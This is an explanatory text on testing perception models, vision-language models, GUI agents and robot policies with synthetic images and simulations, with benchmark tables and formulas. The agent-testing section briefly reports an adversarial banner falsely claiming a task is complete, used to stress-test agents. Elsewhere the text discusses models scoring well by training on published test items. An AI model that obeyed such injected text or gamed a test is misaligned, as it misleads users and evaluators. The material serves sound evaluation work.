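Face recognition researchers have directly tested the third standard, the same ranking. Synthetic test sets are useful to them because collecting real faces raises privacy and consent problems. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) ran 24 publicly available models on 12 synthetic sets and seven real ones. From each synthetic set, they drew 3,000 pairs of images meant to show the same person and 3,000 meant to show different people.

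They compared rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's positions in the two rankings. Renderer 2 in the earlier example swaps two of three detectors, so Σ dᵢ² = 2 and ρ = 0.5.

A face recognition system gives each pair a similarity score and accepts pairs above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches between strangers but rejects more genuine pairs. Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore measured the share of genuine pairs rejected when the threshold allows one false match in 100, one in 1,000, or none at all. They also used the point where the two kinds of error are equally common. This table gives the average rank correlation with the real sets for nine of the 12 synthetic sets. The last column measures how much their images differ from the real ones:

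| Synthetic set | Average of the four measures | No false matches allowed | Image distance from real sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | 0.87 | 0.79 | 32–64 |
| Vec2Face | 0.87 | 0.77 | 52–92 |
| DCFace | 0.77 | 0.67 | 37–68 |
| Digi2Real | 0.73 | 0.65 | 93–137 |
| CemiFace | 0.65 | 0.59 | 26–58 |
| SynFace | 0.61 | 0.49 | 125–197 |
| Langevin-DisCo | 0.40 | 0.29 | 61–112 |
| SynMulti-PIE | 0.03 | 0.09 | 122–182 |
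| ControlFace10k | −0.52 | −0.56 | 230–352 |

With 24 models, a correlation of 0.87 means that a model's rank is typically three or four places away from its rank on real faces. This is good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to choose between close rivals. Testing on ControlFace10k is worse than not testing, because a customer who picked its top-ranked model would tend to get one of the weaker ones. ControlFace10k and SynMulti-PIE are the two sets designed for testing, while the two best sets were made for training.

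Real test sets don't agree perfectly with each other, so it is fair to judge synthetic sets against that level of agreement. With no false matches allowed, each real set's average correlation with the other real sets is between 0.58 and 0.78. The synthetic sets MorphFace and Vec2Face, at 0.79 and 0.77, do about as well as the best real sets. When one false match in 1,000 is allowed, the real sets' averages rise to between 0.89 and 0.97. Borsukiewicz and colleagues give MorphFace 0.88 in one table and 0.95 in another at this threshold, so it is unclear whether it falls just below that range or well inside it.

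Agreement is weakest at the strictest threshold because very few pairs determine that threshold. With 3,000 pairs of different people, a threshold that allows no false matches depends on the single pair the model scores as most similar. If a generator gives two supposedly different people nearly the same face, that pair can set the threshold for the whole test. A threshold that allows one false match in 1,000 still depends on only about three pairs. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute the weak agreement to such lookalikes, which are unnaturally common in some synthetic sets.

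A synthetic set can rank models correctly and still give the wrong error rates. When no false matches are allowed, the share of genuine pairs rejected on MorphFace or Vec2Face differs from the share on real sets by an average of 24 percentage points. Accuracy differs by only about three points. A customer could use these two sets to compare models, but not to predict how often a model would reject a real employee at a door.

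The comparison may also be biased. Seven of the 24 models had learned only from synthetic faces, some of them from generators that also produced the test sets, including Vec2Face. A model may have an advantage on faces from the generator it learned from.

### Why realistic images can still make a poor test

The image distance in the table is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common measure of how realistic a set of generated images is. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the FID compares the real and generated lists:

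FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2 (Σᵣ Σ_g)^½).

Here μᵣ and μ_g are the averages of the real and generated lists, Σᵣ and Σ_g describe how the numbers vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If each list had only one number, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A low FID therefore means the two collections have similar averages and spreads.

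CemiFace has a lower FID than Vec2Face against every real set for which the researchers calculated it, but it ranks the models much less accurately. One reason is that FID doesn't use the labels. Shuffling the names in a set so that every "same person" pair showed two strangers would make the set worthless as a test without changing its FID.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that a low FID is necessary but not sufficient. The evidence clearly shows that it is not sufficient, but the evidence that it is necessary comes mainly from four sets with very high FIDs, all of which did poorly or moderately. Between the extremes, FID and performance are only loosely related. Digi2Real has a higher FID than CemiFace but ranks the models better, and SynFace does better than Langevin-DisCo despite a higher FID. A tester can reject a set because its FID is very high, but needs some results on real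 images to accept one.

### The same answer from different evidence

The fourth standard is the hardest to test. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tried to measure whether a model uses the same parts of a real scene and its synthetic copy. They used KITTI, a set of real street recordings, and Virtual KITTI 2, which follows the same camera path frame by frame in a rendered world. Ten diffusion-based generators made new copies of 96 KITTI scenes. The researchers ran three models on the real and generated images without changing the models. One predicts a steering angle, one marks the drivable area, and one marks lane lines.

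They define decisive evidence as the part of an image that has to change for the output to change. To find it, a program starts with the original image x and looks for a similar image x′ that minimises

(s(x′) − t)² + w × mean|x′ − x| + λ × roughness(x′).

Here s is a single number that summarises the output, such as the steering angle. The target t is 0.1 away from the original value, and the other two terms keep the change small and smooth. Among the versions that achieve at least 80% of the intended shift, the program keeps the one that changes the pixels least. The amount of change at each pixel gives a map of the evidence. The researchers averaged each map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells and used the mean squared difference between the real and synthetic maps as the distance between them.

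If the same output usually came from the same evidence, this distance would fall as the outputs agreed more, giving a strongly negative rank correlation. The correlation was +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. Measures of visual similarity also predicted the distance poorly in most cases. In 426 of the 2,880 comparisons (14.8%), the synthetic image did well on appearance and output but poorly on evidence. About 13.5% would have done so if performance on evidence were unrelated to performance on appearance and output.

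Images that match their target pictures less closely can still produce output closer to that on real photographs. One generator's images had three times the average pixel error of the plainest generator's, but the drivable area marked on them overlapped the area marked on the real photographs by 0.58 on average, the best result of all ten generators. The plainest generator reached 0.38.

Safaei and colleagues also tried to use their measures to improve the images. Nine of the ten generators had an additional training goal. Three were rewarded for matching the outputs from real images, three for matching the evidence, and three for matching the evidence grouped by type of object. None of the nine matched the evidence significantly better than the plain generator, and the three that targeted the steering model produced visibly broken pictures. A lighter adjustment had helped in an earlier study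 by the same group. The new test used only 96 pairs, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

### How much the weak correlations prove

A noisy measure would also produce weak correlations, so the researchers had to show that their distance responds to a real change in the evidence a model uses. They retrained two copies of the steering model on images with a small patch in the top left corner. For one copy, the brightness of the patch indicated the correct steering angle and the road provided no useful information. For the other, the patch was meaningless, so the copy still had to use the road.

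They then set the patch on 60 new images so that both copies agreed equally well with the original model. The copy that used the patch had an evidence map concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the chance level, compared with 0.7 times for the other copy. Its map was also about twice as far from the original model's map as the other copy's was. The method can therefore detect a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason, at least for steering and a patch in a corner. A similar experiment with the other two models didn't work.

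In a second, less favourable check, the researchers repeated part of the study with a simpler way of finding the evidence, the gradient of the output at each pixel. The two methods agreed well on the drivable area (rank correlation 0.87) but hardly at all on steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). For the steering and lane-line models, the measured distance depends mostly on the method, and the weak link between output and evidence may partly reflect measurement error.

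Another limitation is that the study contains few pairs with nearly identical outputs. Even the best generator's images gave a drivable area that overlapped the real one by only 0.58. The study is more useful for showing that a model can give a similar answer for a different reason than for estimating how often this happens.

### What an outsider can do without gradients

Both methods compute gradients through the model, which an outside tester can't do. A companion study, *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), describes the step that finds the evidence as replaceable and notes that the earliest version covered parts of the image and filled them in. A tester can do something similar with queries alone by covering one part of the photograph at a time, recording how much the confidence drops, and repeating this on the synthetic copy. If the largest drops occur in different places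 in the two images, the system is using different evidence.

With a grid of 8 by 4 cells, this takes 33 queries per image, including the uncovered original, or 6,336 for 96 pairs. The finer grid in the gradient study would take 49,344 queries. Covering whole objects, such as the legs, the shadow or the kerb, needs fewer queries and gives results that are easier to interpret. The scene file shows where these objects are in the copy, but a person has to mark them in the photograph.

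Covering part of an image also makes the image unnatural. A grey square may lower the detector's confidence because the detector has never seen one, and filling the hole with generated background can leave distortions, as it did in the street scenes described earlier. The tester should apply the same cover to a patch of empty sky and subtract any drop in confidence it causes there. Covering one part at a time also misses parts that can substitute for each other. If the detector needs only the head or the legs, covering either one alone changes nothing, so the tester must cover both to see that they matter.

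If the service doesn't return confidence scores, the tester can enlarge the cover until the box disappears and compare the sizes needed in the photograph and the copy. The tester can also change both images in the same way, for example by adding blur in small steps, and compare the points at which the detector fails. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that these controlled changes need no access to a system's internals. If the detector misses a pedestrian at mild blur in the copy but only at strong blur in the photograph, the copy poorly predicts how the detector will perform with a dirty lens, even if the outputs for the unblurred images match.

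### Pairing real and synthetic scenes

Most of these comparisons need a real and a synthetic version of the same scene. The tester can start with a real recording and rebuild it in simulation, as in Virtual KITTI, or start with a scene file and stage the same scene with a dummy and a real camera. The second method is slower but lets the tester choose scenes near the limit of what the system can do, where small differences between the versions are most likely to change whether it passes. Easy daytime scenes would show excellent agreement simply because the system passes nearly all of them in both versions.

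A difference in position between the real and synthetic images can be mistaken for a difference in realism. In the night street example, an error of half a degree in the camera's direction moves the pedestrian by about 9 pixels, or three quarters of the width of the box, so even a detector that draws both boxes perfectly would seem to give very different outputs. The tester should compare each box with the correct position in its own image.

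Even two photographs of the same scene can give different results, because people move and the light changes. The tester can measure this variation by photographing each scene twice. If the detector's output differs between the two photographs in 3% of scenes, and between a photograph and its synthetic copy in 5%, most of the apparent reality gap may be ordinary variation. Borsukiewicz and colleagues used the same baseline when they compared the real face sets with each other.

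Results vary more from run to run in closed-loop tests, because small differences can grow as the car moves. To compare real and simulated failure rates, the tester needs several runs of each scenario both in the real world and in simulation, all judged by the same definition of failure.

As in the previous section, the pairs must differ from those used to adjust the renderer. If the simulator learned the scene from a recorded drive, some pairs should also show the scene from viewpoints off the recorded path.

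### Agreement among several simulators

Real-world tests are expensive, so a tester may want to discard some false alarms first, for example by running the same scenario in a second simulator. A failure caused by a quirk of the first simulator will often disappear in the second.

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) used three simulators together (BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey) to search for failures in three systems that keep a car in its lane. On one 70 m road with three bends, the car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in BeamNG and Donkey.

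MultiSim runs each road in two simulators and searches for roads on which the car strays far from the centre of the lane, by a similar distance in both. The researchers then ran a sample of the failures five times in a third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if it occurred every time. For comparison, they searched with one simulator and checked the failures in the other two. They also tried an older method that searches separately in two simulators and then combines the results.

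| Search method | Share of failures that held in the remaining simulators |
|---|---|
| One simulator | 47% |
| Two simulators, combined afterwards | 65% |
| Two simulators, combined during the search | 70% |

More than half of the failures found with a single simulator didn't hold in the other two. Even among failures on which two simulators agreed during the search, 30% didn't occur reliably in a third. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because failures found with one simulator had to pass two further checks and those found with two had to pass only one.

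None of this involved a real car, so "valid" means only that all three simulators agree. How much agreement helps depends on whether the simulators have the same faults. Suppose a search in one simulator finds 100 failures, of which 50 would also happen on a real road and 50 are false alarms. A second simulator reproduces 45 of the real failures and 10 of the false alarms. Keeping only the failures that occur in both leaves 55, of which 82% are real. But if the two simulators share most of their faults, the second may reproduce 40 of the false alarms instead of 10. That leaves 85 failures, of which only 53% are real.

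Different simulators could plausibly share faults. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and the same simplified physics, in which objects don't bend. Testing a pedestrian detector in two renderers that load the same 3D model of a person may have a similar problem, because any flaw in the model appears in both. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their mapping that agreement between simulators doesn't establish agreement with the physical world.

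The filter also does not reduce false confidence. In the example, it discarded five real failures, and a tester who recorded those scenes as passes would increase false confidence. A scene on which simulators disagree is a good candidate for a real-world test.

### What authorities accept

Safety authorities and rating organisations accept simulated results under conditions that resemble these checks. Guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules, recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines also call for a justification when someone applies the results to scenarios outside that comparison. For instance, a carmaker that has checked its simulator only in dry daylight would have to explain why the results also apply to a wet night.

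Euro NCAP, the European organisation that publishes safety ratings for new cars, has a protocol for virtual tests. It requires evidence that the simulation model is good enough, and physical tests to check the results. The protocol also permits idealised perception, in which the simulated car receives correct information about its surroundings instead of detecting them. Like the tests described earlier that skip perception, such a test cannot reveal perception errors.

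Bosch and the chip maker NVIDIA have published similar frameworks, both of which tie the assessment of a simulation to the claim and the decision it is meant to support. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, is running a project on how to exchange information about simulation quality. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that researchers still have to turn such principles into measurable limits, including how much difference between simulation and reality an assessor should tolerate for a given claim.

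They also warn that the evidence can become outdated. Retraining the perception system, changing a sensor model or modifying the vehicle can all change the reality gap, and an update that makes a simulator more accurate in some conditions can make it less accurate in others. A carmaker usually knows when it has made one of these changes and can repeat the affected comparisons. The customer of an online detector may not know, so it helps to keep a small set of photographs with their synthetic copies and send both to the service regularly. If the detector's results on the photographs and the copies begin to differ more often than before, the earlier comparison no longer supports the synthetic results.

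## Testing vision-language models with generated images

Unlike a pedestrian detector, which always does the same task and returns boxes, a vision-language model takes a picture and a question and replies in words. The tester therefore also has to write the question and interpret the reply. If the question is whether two circles overlap, and the model replies "They are very close, but I can't see a clear overlap", a program can't easily tell whether this means no. Testers therefore ask for the final answer in a fixed form, such as "Yes" or "No" in curly brackets. Some replies still don't use that form, and *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a study of counting, scored these as wrong.

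The service may also do things the tester can't see. For example, like the upload service described earlier, it may shrink large images and so hide a narrow gap between two circles. To check for this, the tester can draw the same scene at several sizes. If accuracy stops rising above a certain size, the service may be shrinking larger images to that size.

Hidden reasoning also complicates these tests. Jia and colleagues asked the models for a single number, but Gemini 3.7 Flash typically produced about 480 tokens (pieces of words) of hidden reasoning first, and Grok 4.20 about 1,900. Turning this reasoning off in GPT-5 mini lowered its accuracy by 9 percentage points.

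Access to tools can greatly change a vision-language model's score. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% of a set of visual puzzles by looking at them, and 50.6% when it could write and run its own image-processing code. A tester who doesn't know whether a service runs code in the background can't tell whether they have measured the model's ability to solve problems by looking or its ability to solve them with code.

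### Two circles

The circle test needs only a short program. It picks a diameter φ, a gap g and a direction, and places the centres φ + g apart on either side of the middle of the image. In an image 700 pixels wide, with a diameter of 100, a gap of 5 and a direction of 45 degrees, the centres are at (312.9, 312.9) and (387.1, 387.1). The correct answer comes from the coordinates:

gap = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²) − φ.

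The circles overlap if the result is negative and are apart if it is positive. If the program draws outlines instead of filled circles, a line of width w centred on the edge extends w/2 beyond each circle, so the visible gap is g − w. With a 6-pixel line, the two circles in the example touch in the picture, although the formula gives a gap of 5 pixels.

In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested models on 768 images of paired filled circles, combining 16 gaps with four diameters, four directions and three image sizes. The gaps ranged from an overlap of a quarter of the diameter to a separation of half the diameter. They list chance as 50%, but the circles are separate at ten of the 16 gaps, so a model that always answers "No" scores at least 62.5%. Drawing equal numbers of overlapping and separate pairs would reduce that score to 50%. The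 tester can then plot accuracy against the gap, as in the response curves described earlier.

### New images from a new seed

Once a test is on the internet, its images and answers may end up in a model's training data. A tester who has the program that generated the images can replace them with new ones. The program makes all its random choices from a starting number called a seed. Others can check a result by running the program with the same seed to reproduce the images, and a new seed gives images that no model has seen. Suppose a model scores 95% on 768 published images and 80% on 768 new ones made with the same settings. The standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so the 15-point drop is strong evidence that the model memorised published items.

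Even if the tester uses a new seed, a developer can run the same program to make a million training examples. The model may then do well on circles on a white background without improving on anything else. To check for this, the tester can change what the original program kept fixed, such as the shapes or the background.

Zhang and colleagues use a program to draw each puzzle from a seed, then an image generator to turn the drawing into a realistic picture. For example, a tangle of curves becomes ropes on driftwood. The generator could add or lose a rope, which would make the stored answer wrong. But one of the three people who took the test matched the stored answers on 83 of the 85 puzzles, so few of those answers can be wrong.

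### The seven tasks of 2024

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues gave seven tasks to four commercial models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table splits the task of counting overlapping shapes into circles and pentagons:

| Task | Chance | Average of the four | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines | 33% | 57% | 75% |
| Say whether two circles overlap or touch | 50% | 87% | 94% |
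| Name the circled letter in a word | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20% | 39% | 66% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20% | 31% | 78% |
| Count nested squares | 25% | 75% | 92% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 47% | 74% |
| Count the paths between two subway stations | 33% | 49% | 58% |

The four models averaged 58%, and the researchers expected people to score 100%. Crowding caused much of the difficulty. When the researchers moved the circles apart, both Claude models counted them correctly at least 96% of the time.

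The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the output of the image-processing part of two small open models. It solved the two-circle and line-crossing tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. The information needed for these tasks was therefore present in both models, but the language part failed to use it. An outsider can't run this check on a commercial model.

Willison (2024), a software developer, found the failures useful to know about but objected to the title because he thought they didn't justify calling the models "blind". The results from the two open models support him. *Are VLMs Really Blind* (2024) uses a program that asks the model for a caption guided by keywords such as "count, intersections, circles" before asking the question. If the caption improves the answer, the model could see something that the original question had failed to draw out.

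Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that some chat websites gave worse answers than the same models did through their makers' APIs, perhaps because of added instructions or further training. Customers should therefore test the version they plan to use.

### What newer models can do

Jia and colleagues tested nine models on images of up to 60 black dots and on two sets of photographs. The second column of this table gives the largest number of dots up to which a model's smoothed accuracy stays at 80% or more, using additional images of up to 200 dots for the two strongest models. The other columns give the share of exactly correct counts:

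| Model | Reliable up to | Dots (1–60) | Photographs (8–80 objects) | Photographs (2–10 objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 100% | 52% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 96% | 51% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 72% | 24% | 74% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 66% | 22% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 54% | 14% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 52% | 11% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 48% | 25% | 66% |
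| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 48% | 12% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 36% | 23% | 71% |

Counting separate shapes is no longer a weakness for the two strongest Gemini models, but it still is for several others. Estimates of their limits are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for Grok 4.20 runs from 3 to 20 dots.

Vision-language models are still poor at following lines and separating tangled shapes. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested six models on 17 kinds of puzzle, with five examples of each. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 10.6%, but got zero on 11 of the 17 kinds. People averaged 96.1%. The six models failed all 30 attempts at counting tangled loops and traced only one of 30 mazes correctly. In three tasks that require listing, in order, what a path passes, the models usually went wrong within the first two steps. GPT-5.5's highest reasoning setting cost nearly a hundred times as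 much per puzzle as its lowest, but raised its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%.

These puzzles are harder than the 2024 tasks, so the low scores don't mean models have got worse. Running code helps with some of them. When it could run code, Claude Fable 5 solved 10 of the 25 path-following puzzles but none of the tangled loops. It took about 14 minutes per puzzle, while a person needs about half a minute.

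### Answers from memory

A model can give the right answer without analyzing the image closely. In the 2024 test, when Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted the overlapping circles in images with more than five, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time, probably because the Olympic logo has five rings.

To control for this, the tester can alter a familiar object so that the remembered answer is wrong. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a leg to 91 kinds of animal and checked the pictures by hand. They also altered logos, flags, game boards and other subjects. Five models answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly but averaged 17% on the altered ones. The models counted the legs of three-legged birds correctly 1% of the time, so their perfect score on the ordinary pictures is weak evidence that they can count legs.

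About 76% of the answers to the altered pictures matched the usual fact, such as two legs for a bird. This is only partial evidence that the models answered from memory, because a model that misses an added leg also answers "two". Writing the object's name on the picture lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points, which is stronger evidence.

Newer models do much better on this test. The best model in 2025 scored 20%. Seed, the AI group of the Chinese company ByteDance, reports 81% for its own Seed2.0 Lite, 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43% for GPT-5.4. However, these are a developer's own figures. Some of the gain may also come from training on the test images or similar ones, since Vo and colleagues had published their images and code. A tester could check for this by adding legs to other animals.

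A simpler control is to ask the question without the image. GPT-5.5 solved 2 of Zhang and colleagues' 85 puzzles this way, so it couldn't guess many answers from the questions alone. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) applies this control to MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions whose makers had already removed those that models could answer without the images. It compares three models' answers to each question with and without the image. If a model is right both times, its correct answer with the image is not evidence that it used the image.

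### Misunderstood questions and changes of wording

A model may also fail because it misunderstands the question. To check, the tester can describe the scene in text: two circles, each 100 pixels wide, with centres at (313, 313) and (387, 387). If the model correctly answers that they don't overlap but gets the picture wrong, it understood the question and misread the image. If it fails on both, the cause is unclear, because the text version requires arithmetic that the picture doesn't. The tester can then ask the same question about pictures of circles that are far apart and circles that overlap heavily. A model that gets both kinds right probably understands what "overlap" means.

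Moving information from text into an image can itself cause errors. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) tests models on the same questions as plain text and as images of that text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.6 points lower on the images, and GPT-5.2 scored 11.7 points lower. The tester should therefore keep the question out of the image unless reading text is part of the test.

Small changes in wording can affect the score too. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked about every pair of circles twice, once with "overlapping" and once with "touching". Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.5% with the first word and 95.2% with the second, a difference of 67 images. Circles that touch at exactly one point arguably don't overlap, but only 48 images show such a pair, too few to explain the whole difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro's two scores were less than a point apart. A tester should use several paraphrases and report the score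 for each.

The tester should also repeat each question unchanged, because a model's answers to the same question can vary. Jia and colleagues asked models to mark and count dots from top to bottom, then from bottom to top. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same count both times for only 44% of the images. When it counted twice in the same order, the counts matched for only 65%. Changing the order therefore accounts for about 21 points of the disagreement, and the other 35 points would have occurred anyway.

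### From circles to photographs

It is reasonable to question whether tests with circles and grids matter for a model that will read invoices or count stock. Bare drawings can also make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly counted the rows and columns of empty grids 60% of the time, but 89% of the time when each cell contained a word, as in most real tables.

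Simple drawings can test one ability in isolation. A wrong answer about a photograph of a crowded shelf could come from poor light, hidden objects, an unfamiliar product or poor counting. Most of these causes are absent when the image is black dots on white. Simple drawings can also reveal a weakness that broad tests miss. GPT-4o beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven established benchmarks but did worse on the simple drawings. This shows that the drawings measure something different, but not that the difference matters to a customer.

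Jia and colleagues scored the same nine models on dots and on photographs, which allows a rough check of how well the two agree. The rank correlation is 0.54 for crowded photographs and 0.66 for those with 2 to 10 objects, but with only nine models, a correlation below about 0.7 could easily be due to chance. Much of the agreement also comes from the two strong Gemini models. Without them, the correlations fall to about 0 and 0.3, so the dot scores separate the best models from the rest but help little in choosing among the others.

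High scores on dot images also don't carry over to photographs. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the correct count for all the dot images but for only 52% of the crowded photographs. A customer who needs counts from photographs should test the model on photographs and use drawings to investigate the failures.

Jia and colleagues also investigated failures on the photographs themselves. They let the model place a numbered mark on each object it counted, then compared the marks with the objects' known positions. For every 100 objects in the crowded photographs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite left 38 unmarked, marked only about 4 twice, and placed about 25 marks where there was no object. These false marks can partly offset the omissions, making the total look nearly right even when the model counted badly.

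## Testing agents in simulated surroundings

An agent acts on what it reads, so a misreading changes what it sees next, whereas a vision-language model that misreads one picture only gives one wrong answer. Suppose an agent has to move a dentist appointment from 13 June to 20 June in an online calendar. If it reads 13 as 18, it opens the wrong day, finds another appointment there, and may move that one instead. Stored screenshots don't respond to the agent's actions, so the tester needs a closed-loop test, as with driving systems.

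### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent reads 99% of screens correctly and a task takes 100 steps. If the errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, the probability of a run without any error is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37.

An agent that reads 99% of screens correctly has an 82% chance of completing a 20-step task without an error, assuming one screen per step and independent errors. To complete 90% of 100-step runs without an error, it would have to read about 99.9% of screens correctly.

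Both assumptions matter a lot. If the agent notices and undoes half of its misreadings, 61% of the runs end without a lasting error (0.995¹⁰⁰). Errors may also cluster. If the agent reads nine websites out of ten perfectly and misreads 10% of the screens on the tenth, it still reads 99% of screens correctly on average, and about 90% of its runs are free of errors. But one misreading can also lead the agent to unfamiliar screens, where it makes more mistakes. A per-screen score doesn't determine how many tasks the agent completes, so the tester has to run whole tasks.

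### The state of the world as ground truth

An agent can reach the same goal by many routes, so no single click is correct at a given step. But the tester built the calendar and knows it should end up with the dentist appointment on 20 June and everything else unchanged.

Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025), in *OpenApps*, compare the complete contents of the simulated apps with a target:

r = 1 if s_t = s_target, and 0 otherwise,

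where s_t is the state of the apps after step t. They reject two simpler rules. Comparing the agent's clicks with a human demonstration would fail an agent that took a different valid route. Checking only for the requested change would pass an agent that moved the dentist appointment and also deleted a birthday.

An exact match can be too strict. For example, the agent might retype "Dentist" as "dentist", so the tester has to decide which differences matter. The final state can also fail to show harm done along the way. If the agent sends a private message to the wrong person and then deletes it, the apps may look right at the end, although a real recipient would have read it. A log of everything the agent sends would show the mistake.

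### Simulated screens

OpenApps has six working apps: a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a code editor and a shop. Text files set their appearance and contents, so a tester can change one line and rerun the same task. Ullrich and colleagues used eight variations, including a dark theme, a hard-to-read script font, German text, long descriptions, and adversarial text such as a banner claiming that the task is complete. They ran seven agents more than 10,000 times, mainly on 15 simple tasks such as adding milk to a to-do list.

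The same agent could do well in one version and badly in another:

| Agent | Measure | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | Success, average over tasks | 63% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Success at sending a message | 75% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | Success at sending a message | 42% | 0% |

Kimi-VL did worst with German or adversarial text. UI-TARS, an agent that sees only screenshots, did worse with the dark theme. A higher screen resolution usually helped UI-TARS but lowered its success in the dark theme. Qwen2.5-VL opened an app unrelated to the task in 3% of runs in the ordinary version and in 40% to 45% of runs with long or adversarial text.

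The averages use three random seeds per task, and noise tends to exaggerate the gap between the best and worst averages. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop from 63% to 4%, but the figures for single tasks are less certain. The agents date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be steadier.

A tester can add pop-ups in the same way, at a chosen step and position. If the agent fails only when the pop-up covers the button it needs, it probably can't close the pop-up. If the agent also fails when the pop-up is in an empty corner, the pop-up's text is probably distracting it.

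*Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that such studies mostly use artificial or temporary changes. A real calendar contains years of appointments, which differ from person to person. To learn how an agent will serve customers, a tester should therefore also vary what the apps contain, for example by putting three dentist appointments in the calendar instead of one.

### Separating misreading from poor planning

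When an agent fails, it may have misread the screen, or it may have read it correctly and chosen the wrong action. To help tell which, the tester can repeat the task with the page given as text. Browsers already produce a text version, called the accessibility tree, for people who use screen readers. It lists the page's headings, buttons and fields.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks in both forms:

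| | Succeeds with text | Fails with text |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with screenshots | 55 | 5 |
| Fails with screenshots | 30 | 10 |

In the 30 tasks where the agent succeeded only with the text version, it could plan well enough once it knew what was on the page, so a perception error is the likely cause of the failure without it. In the ten tasks that failed both ways, poor planning is more likely. In the remaining five, the text may have left something out, such as the red colour of a warning.

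Agents' results vary from run to run, so the tester should repeat each task several times. If an agent succeeds in 70% of runs regardless of format, running each task once per format would still put 21% of tasks in the "only text" cell by chance (0.7 × 0.3).

The text version also makes clicking easier. With text, the agent can usually name a button by its number, while with a screenshot it may have to give the button's position in pixels. An agent that reads the page correctly but clicks 20 pixels too low will appear to have misread it. To rule this out, the tester can draw numbers on the buttons in the screenshot and let the agent choose a button by number.

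In the OpenApps tests, GPT-4o and Claude received the text as well as the screenshot, and their success still varied widely between versions of the apps, so misreading the screenshot probably doesn't fully explain the variation. But Ullrich and colleagues gave each agent the inputs that suited it best, so comparing UI-TARS with the others doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

Some products accept only screenshots. For these, the tester can show the same page in large black type on white, without pictures or decoration. If an agent that failed on the original page succeeds on this version, it probably misread the original.

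### Robots in reconstructed scenes

A robot's control program, called a policy, turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Testing it on a real robot takes time, because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. Researchers therefore test policies in simulation and check whether the results agree with a smaller number of real trials.

They usually report the correlation between simulated and real success rates, which is 1 if the two rise together along a straight line. They also report how badly the simulator misorders the policies, using a measure called mean maximum rank violation:

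MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × wᵢⱼ.

Here n is the number of policies, Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and wᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator ranks policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 70% and 40% of real trials, and in 50%, 55% and 20% of simulated ones. The simulator swaps the first two, whose real success rates differ by 0.10, so the MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3 = 0.07. The correlation between real and simulated success rates is 0.93, even though every simulated rate is at least 15 points too low and the simulator ranks the wrong policy first.

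According to *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), SIMPLER (2024) was the first system to show that simulation could predict how policies trained on real robots would perform. SIMPLER pasted backgrounds from real photographs behind simulated objects. This doesn't work when the camera moves, as it does on the many newer robots with a wrist camera. Jain and colleagues also report that SIMPLER's results don't correlate strongly with real performance for recent general-purpose policies.

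PolaRiS starts with a two-to-five-minute video of the real scene. Software turns the video into a Gaussian splat, which supplies the images, and a solid surface model, which a physics engine uses to calculate collisions. Another program makes models of the movable objects from photographs. The simulated results had an average correlation of 0.9 with real trials across several scenes, and a correlation of 0.98 with RoboArena, a large set of real-robot tests.

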